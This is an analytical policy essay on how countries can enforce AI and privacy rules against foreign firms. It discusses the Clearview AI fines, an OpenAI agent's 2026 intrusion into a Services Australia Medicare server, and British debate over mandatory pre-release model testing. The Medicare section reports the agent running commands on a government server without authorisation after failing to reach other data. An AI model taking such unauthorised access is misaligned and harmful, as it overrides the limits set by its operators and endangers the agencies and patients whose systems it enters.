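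In 2023 a tribunal held that the ICO had no authority to do either, but a higher tribunal disagreed on appeal in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges held that Clearview's work relates to monitoring the behaviour of British residents, so British privacy law applies to it wherever it is based. They also rejected the company's argument that work for foreign police and government agencies falls outside that law. They sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

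Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. One issue is whether Clearview monitors people itself or only helps its customers do so (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. More than four years after the fine, the parties are still arguing about whether the ICO had the power to impose it, and the ICO cannot collect it while appeals continue.

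On the European mainland, Clearview has not paid its fines. noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, puts the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines at roughly €100 million and says Clearview did not challenge those decisions in court. Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* reports that the company cites its lack of a European base as a reason not to comply. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so European regulators generally cannot use them to collect.

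The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. The campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face prison. Those threats would matter most if the managers travelled to Europe.

An order to pay damages is more likely to be enforced than a fine, because many American states, including California, enforce foreign judgments that compensate a victim. The hospital in the example could therefore win damages in London and collect them from the parent in California, while the regulator's much larger fine went unpaid.

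### The Medicare breach in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

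| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

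OpenAI had sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

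If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have known by mid-August. The requirement would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach. The company found it during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews, in which its models searched about 50 petabytes of data. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. No government could have done that search with the records in its own country. Labs should therefore be required to monitor their agents' logs as well as to report breaches.

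The Australian government said its inquiry would examine whether it could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* considers how criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system accesses data without permission.

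Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, with a maximum of two years in prison for an individual. The offence covers an intrusion from abroad if the result occurs in Australia, though the attorney-general must consent to prosecuting a foreign company for conduct wholly overseas. Australia's authority to prosecute therefore looks fairly secure, but proving the offence would be much harder, because the prosecution must show that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The agent cannot be a defendant, but a court could find the company at fault if it had authorised or permitted the intrusion, or if its corporate culture had encouraged or tolerated such conduct. Running an agent without the usual safeguards may have been careless, but that is not enough for this offence.

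Privacy law offers even less help. The Privacy Act 1988 applies to foreign companies that do business in Australia, but it concerns personal information, and OpenAI reported no access to any. The Act's duty to notify people of a data breach generally falls on the organisation that held the data, here Services Australia, not on the intruder.

Prosecutors would also have to choose the right defendant. Press reports usually refer just to "OpenAI", a name that several companies share. OpenAI announced a Sydney office in 2025, and a local company would be easy to serve with legal papers. But it would be responsible for the breach only if it had helped to run the agent, and the more likely defendant is whichever American company ran it. Kwon flew in from the United States to testify, but Australian MPs could not have forced him to.

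On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by his department (PM&C) and other agencies. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* has separate chapters on reporting and criminal offences. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a cautiously worded recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told MPs they would welcome compulsory reporting.

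The review also recommended looking at criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Such an offence could remove the need to prove that OpenAI intended the intrusion. Australia has had a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The government plans to legislate in 2027. It also plans a dedicated regulator able to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A new offence would not normally apply to the breach of June 2026, because governments rarely make criminal law retrospective.

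### What a local office adds

If OpenAI researchers in Sydney had been running the Medicare agent, Australian officials could have compelled them to answer questions in September instead of relying on the company's account. They could also have searched the office for messages from June, July and August to see whether anyone had noticed the breach earlier. Having an office in Sydney would not by itself have exposed the breach, but once officials knew about it, the company would have had much less control over what they learned.

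A local office helps less with collecting money. The example branch's lease, equipment and bank balance belong to the subsidiary, so they can be used to pay the subsidiary's fines but normally not the parent's. To collect a fine from the parent, a British court could take its shares in the subsidiary and order their sale, though a buyer might pay little for a research company without a model. The parent's British customers are a better source of money. If a bank in London owes the parent £20 million for using its model, a court can order the bank to pay the regulator instead. Clearview had no such income for the ICO to intercept, but an American lab with large British sales does, whether or not it employs anyone in London.

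A court can also fine, disqualify or imprison the local office's directors for their own offences. An AI act could hold them responsible for offences the company commits with their consent or through their neglect, as the National Security and Investment Act does. The Online Safety Act goes further by letting Ofcom require a company that receives an information notice to name a senior manager, who commits an offence if they fail to take all reasonable steps to ensure the company answers properly.

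Executives in California are harder to prosecute. Britain can ask the United States to extradite them, but the treaty requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. Lying to investigators or destroying evidence might qualify, but failing to send AISI a safety report would not unless American law had a similar offence. A British arrest warrant would still keep an executive away from the London office, which would be inconvenient for someone who runs teams there.

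### Punishing employees for decisions made abroad

A frustrated government may punish local staff for the parent company's actions because they are the easiest to reach. On 1 March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because WhatsApp had not handed over messages in a drug investigation. Facebook owned WhatsApp but ran it separately, and WhatsApp said it could not supply messages it did not have. Another judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day. His arrest put pressure on the parent company, but he had no power to produce the messages.

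The same could happen at the example branch if the regulator demanded the parent's emails and, when they did not arrive, threatened the subsidiary's managing director with prison. The managing director could ask the parent in California for them but could do nothing more if it refused. Jailing a person for another company's refusal is unjust, and it would also damage the next investigation. Researchers who feared prosecution would consult lawyers before speaking to inspectors, ask colleagues to take them off incident alerts, or move to America. The parent might appoint a managing director who knew nothing about the models and so had no information to give inspectors.

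An AI act can avoid most of this by punishing employees only for things within their control. A researcher who deletes the March alert after the regulator asks for it, or a director who lies to inspectors about it, should face prosecution. An employee who asks the parent for a document, records the refusal and reports it to the regulator should have a complete defence. The regulator could then use that record against the parent, which chose to withhold the document and can afford the fine. The act could also allow a court to assume that missing documents would have harmed the parent's case, so that the parent would not benefit from keeping them in California.

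## What a host country risks by using its powers

A British law on frontier AI could leave the country worse off even if it bound every lab in London, because the labs and the US government could respond in ways that British courts can't control. A lab could move its researchers abroad, or sell its newest models in Britain late or not at all. The US government could order a lab to delay or withhold its models, and could also put tariffs on British goods unrelated to AI. An American parent company has little treaty protection in Britain, so it has more reason to ask its own government for help.

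The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. American officials have openly threatened tariffs over digital taxes. Companies have held AI products back from the EU, though mostly because of privacy and competition law. The warning that labs would leave a country over a safety law still has little evidence behind it.

### The dispute of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked AI developers everywhere to let independent testers examine their models before release, according to Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026). The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that the law should not require such testing. He feared that Britain would pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin's *UK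 business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026).

Reynolds makes a serious argument that a British law could weaken the country's security. Frontier models come mainly from the United States and China, so the law would do little to slow their development, but losing access to the models would hurt Britain at once. Criminals and hostile states would keep using AI to find weaknesses in British computer systems, while the hospitals and banks trying to find those weaknesses first might have only older tools. Business Quarter reports that Reynolds made much the same point.

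Officials also worry that a new regulator could lead labs to withdraw the early access they now give AISI voluntarily. This is plausible because in September the White House temporarily asked labs to keep new models from AISI. If a British statute had required the labs to hand those models over, they would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and neither could have backed down quietly.

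Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee has called for legal powers to obtain access to models and for evidence of safety before release. The best argument for such powers is that holding back from legislation did not secure Britain's access to American models. Britain had passed no AI law when it lost access in June 2026, or when AISI's testers lost access that September. AISI already tests many major models before release, so a legal duty would mostly require labs to continue what they do now. It would matter when a lab was tempted to skip a test.

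Metreweli's case starts from the fact that nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. This is especially true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which her proposals also cover. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, according to Newsday's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She compared independent testing to the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and contrasted the £80 million a year that Britain spends on AISI with more than £2 trillion of AI spending worldwide.

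Supporters of voluntary testing and supporters of mandatory testing can both cite the speech. Metreweli asked developers "not to wait to be compelled", which helps a minister who prefers voluntary testing. But aircraft makers and drug companies submit to testing because they cannot lawfully sell without it. For testing to become as routine in AI, some government will probably have to require it.

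Reynolds also said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He is right that Britain cannot slow down a lab in California, but a testing duty would still be useful because Britain would learn what a model could do before criminals started using it. His warning about lost access is harder to dismiss because it is a prediction about how companies and the White House would behave.

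The government may still legislate later. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government first wants common international safeguards, which it will pursue through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of bringing in protections before those talks finish. In September Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

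### Products that reached the EU late

The EU is the best available test of Reynolds's prediction, because it has binding rules for the same labs. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 in both Europe and America. Other products have reached Europe late or only in part.

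| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks | An order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Arrived nearly four months after its launch in the US and Britain | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | Meta's licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; the main dispute was over personal data |
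| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | Arrived about five months late | Apple blamed EU competition law |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora, 2024–25 | Arrived more than eleven weeks late | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |
| Anthropic's most powerful model, 2026 | Arrived about three months late | American export controls, at least at first |

The AI Act is not known to have caused any of these delays. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to EU privacy law, most of which Britain kept after Brexit. Britain had no AI Act, but it waited as long as the EU for Sora.

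The delay in the EU's access to Anthropic's most powerful model counts against Reynolds's argument. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported the delay on 10 September. It began with the American directive in June rather than a rule made in Brussels, though other things may have prolonged it over the summer.

Labs have also made threats they did not carry out. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Technology companies do sometimes withdraw a service when a law makes it more expensive than they think it is worth. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new Canadian law.

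The EU's experience is only partly reassuring for Britain. EU law requires labs to evaluate their own models, but it does not make them hand every model to an outside tester before release, which is the duty Reynolds rejected. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old. Britain's economy is also about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a lab would give up much less by staying away. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. The leading American labs don't sell theirs there, though American security policy and Chinese censorship would probably keep them out even without the assessment.

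Delaying a video generator by three months would harm few people, but the same delay for a model that finds software flaws could leave a power company exposed to attack. A British testing law could reduce that risk by letting selected cyber defenders use a new model while AISI was still testing it.

### Tariffs and the stalled technology deal

American threats of trade retaliation are much better documented. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum warning that the United States would investigate taxes and regulations that discriminated against American companies and respond with tariffs. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how this has affected Britain.

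One target of American pressure is Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services, with more than £25 million of that from British users. The United States threatened tariffs over the tax in 2020 and has since threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Kirkwood suggests that American officials may object even more to Britain's Online Safety Act.

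These disputes have held up the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum of September 2025 on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. The deal broke down almost immediately over digital taxes, online safety and rules on American farm products. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but the two governments still disagreed on the tax and online safety. Britain has also lost some of the promised investment, though OpenAI had other reasons for pausing its main British data centre project.

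Canada gave way under similar pressure. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025 because of its digital services tax, and two days later the Canadian government said it would scrap the tax, just before the first payments were due. Britain has held out longer, keeping its tax for more than six years, though in August 2026 the Burnham government said it was willing to discuss the tax.

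Washington has also punished individuals. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's online safety law, and on four campaigners, two of them British.

A law on AI testing is less certain to provoke the same reaction, since the best-known threats have concerned taxes and online speech. American agencies test frontier models themselves and would find it awkward to call a British test discriminatory. But a law limited to the most powerful models would fall almost entirely on American companies, which is Washington's complaint about the Digital Services Tax. Fear of retaliation can be enough to stop a law. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed their promised AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

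### The courting of Anthropic

Pressure from Washington can also push a lab towards a host country. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its AI, and Trump attacked it publicly. In response, British officials drew up proposals to attract the company, ranging from a larger London office to a stock market listing in both the UK and the US, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*, which cites an April report in the Financial Times. Downing Street supported the plans, and officials expected to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May. The mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, had already written to Amodei to recommend the city's "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment".

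Anthropic announced a London office for 800 people that month. British attention may have helped, but companies usually take months to arrange an office of that size, so the plan probably predated it. One person familiar with the talks called the listing "the dream" but thought it unlikely.

A lab in a dispute with its own government has good reason to keep some staff abroad, which gives a host country some bargaining power. Keeping them there gives the lab little legal protection, because an American order like the one in June also covers its foreign staff in London. Khan's letter also shows how courting a lab can make it harder to regulate. Ministers who attract a company by promising proportionate rules will find it awkward to impose strict ones a year later, and another city could then make the company the same offer.

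### What it costs to move a research team

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety law would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, then signed the milder Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all still headquartered in California. This is weak evidence of how they would react to a strict law, because the milder one requires much less of them.

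There is no well-known case of a frontier lab moving a research team to escape a safety rule. Employers have moved or closed research and engineering teams for other reasons:

- DeepMind closed its office in Edmonton, Canada, in January 2023, when Alphabet was cutting costs. The office had been open for less than six years. Some of its leading researchers were also professors at the University of Alberta and stayed there.
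- Microsoft asked several hundred AI and cloud computing staff in China to consider moving abroad in May 2024, as relations between the United States and China worsened.
- Manus had about 120 employees in China in 2025. It moved about 40 core technical staff to Singapore and laid off most of the others.
- The US Department of Agriculture ordered two research agencies to move from Washington to the Kansas City area in 2019. Of roughly 400 employees told to relocate, about 145 had agreed by the deadline that July.

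In the last two cases, about a third of the staff moved or agreed to move. Neither case is a close match, because Manus chose whom to take and civil servants cannot expect as much money as AI researchers. But if the example branch closed and a third of its staff moved, the parent would keep 100 of the branch's 300 researchers. Many of the other 200 could find work at rival labs nearby, so a company that left London while its rivals stayed would strengthen them.

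The direct expense would be small for a company of Anthropic's size, whose sales were running at more than $30 billion a year by April 2026. Suppose the parent paid £150,000 to move each of the 100, and lost half a year's work, also worth £150,000, in replacing each of the others. The total would be £45 million. The lost time would matter much more, because a new team may take a year to work as well as the old one did.

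Visas could add to the delay. An American company can use the L-1 visa to bring in staff from a foreign subsidiary, but only after those staff have worked for the group abroad for a year. The London labs have been growing fast, so many of their researchers may not yet qualify.

These figures suggest which safety duties might drive a lab away. Keeping records, reporting near misses and giving an AISI tester a desk might cost a few million pounds a year, and no sensible company would break up a research team to avoid that. A duty that delayed the parent's releases worldwide would be a stronger reason to leave. If a new model brought in a tenth of the sales of a company earning $30 billion a year, a one-month delay would cost $250 million in sales.

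A lab that disliked British rules would be more likely to put new jobs in Zurich or California than to move its existing staff. It would not have to announce this, and ministers might notice only after several years, from hiring figures that could have other explanations. The government should therefore track where labs place new research jobs as well as whether they close offices.

### What Britain has to offer

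Britain can bargain only with things that the labs or the American government would miss, such as its researchers and AISI, whose testers find flaws that a lab can fix before the public uses a model. According to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and Britain's AI assurance industry employs more than 12,500 people. But AISI lost access in both June and September, so its skill did not protect it when the American government wanted to keep a model in the United States. American agencies will also need AISI less as their own testers gain experience.

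Coleman and Lawrence propose in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Britain also bargain with land and electricity. American developers are short of sites, power and local tolerance for data centres. Under a "compute for access" deal, the government would offer favourable terms for hosting their machines in return for guaranteed access to their models. If Washington restricted supply again, companies invested in Britain would have a reason to lobby on Britain's behalf.

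Britain is not an especially attractive place to build a data centre. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by Carnegie Endowment researchers that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because it takes ten months longer to connect to the grid. Cavanaugh and Singer report that some projects wait fifteen years and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America. If the delay accounts for most of the lost value, ministers could gain more by connecting a data centre quickly than by subsidising its power.

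A guarantee of access would also depend on whether a court would enforce the contract. Since *Ralli Brothers*, a 1920 case about a shipment of jute, English courts have generally refused to enforce a contractual duty that is illegal where it must be performed. If the model ran in Oregon and the US government banned access from Britain, the company would have a strong defence. The contract should therefore require the company to keep a working copy of the model in the British data centre, so that it could perform the contract there. The company would still face punishment at home for defying an American order, but a British court could enforce the contract, and the machines would be within its jurisdiction.

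Coleman and Lawrence want to secure access, not to make models safe, and a government might use up its bargaining power on access and have none left for safety. It could pursue both by writing a testing clause into the same contract. The company would lose its favourable terms unless it gave AISI each new model a month before running it on the British site.

Britain could also reduce the harm from losing access. Coleman and Lawrence recommend that it control enough computing capacity to run essential public services if American models become unavailable, and keep open-source models ready as substitutes. The substitutes might be weaker, but a government that could manage without the newest model for a few months would have less to fear from passing a safety law.

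### Acting with other countries

A lab can avoid one country's rules by moving its researchers to another, but it has fewer places to go if several hosts adopt the same rules. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. If Britain, Switzerland, Canada and the EU all required outside testing before their residents could work on a frontier model, a lab could not avoid the requirement by moving its London team to Zurich or Toronto.

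Such an agreement would burden labs less if each country accepted the others' tests. Aviation authorities already rely on one another's safety certificates, so an aircraft maker does not have to repeat the whole process in every market. One test by AISI could similarly be enough for every member country, and a lab might prefer that to a separate procedure in each.

Every member would be tempted to cheat, though. If Britain enforced the rules and Switzerland quietly relaxed them, Switzerland would gain the researchers. The United States could also offer one member a better trade deal for leaving. Britain has split from other countries before. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that about 60 countries, including China, supported.

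Burnham's plan is broader. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed Manchester Compact, which Britain would promote through the G20 and which calls for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs the United States and China to join. With them, the compact would cover the countries where most frontier models are made. However, the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules sooner, but it would face American pressure and could not cite American agreement to the rules in response.

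Some possible members have unusual bargaining power. Coleman and Lawrence name the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control important parts of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. A threat to withhold either would get Washington's attention, but it would also invite severe retaliation and hurt the countries making the threat, because chip companies are among their largest exporters and ASML's machines contain American parts. These countries could more credibly use their position to discourage American tariffs on a member that had passed a testing law.
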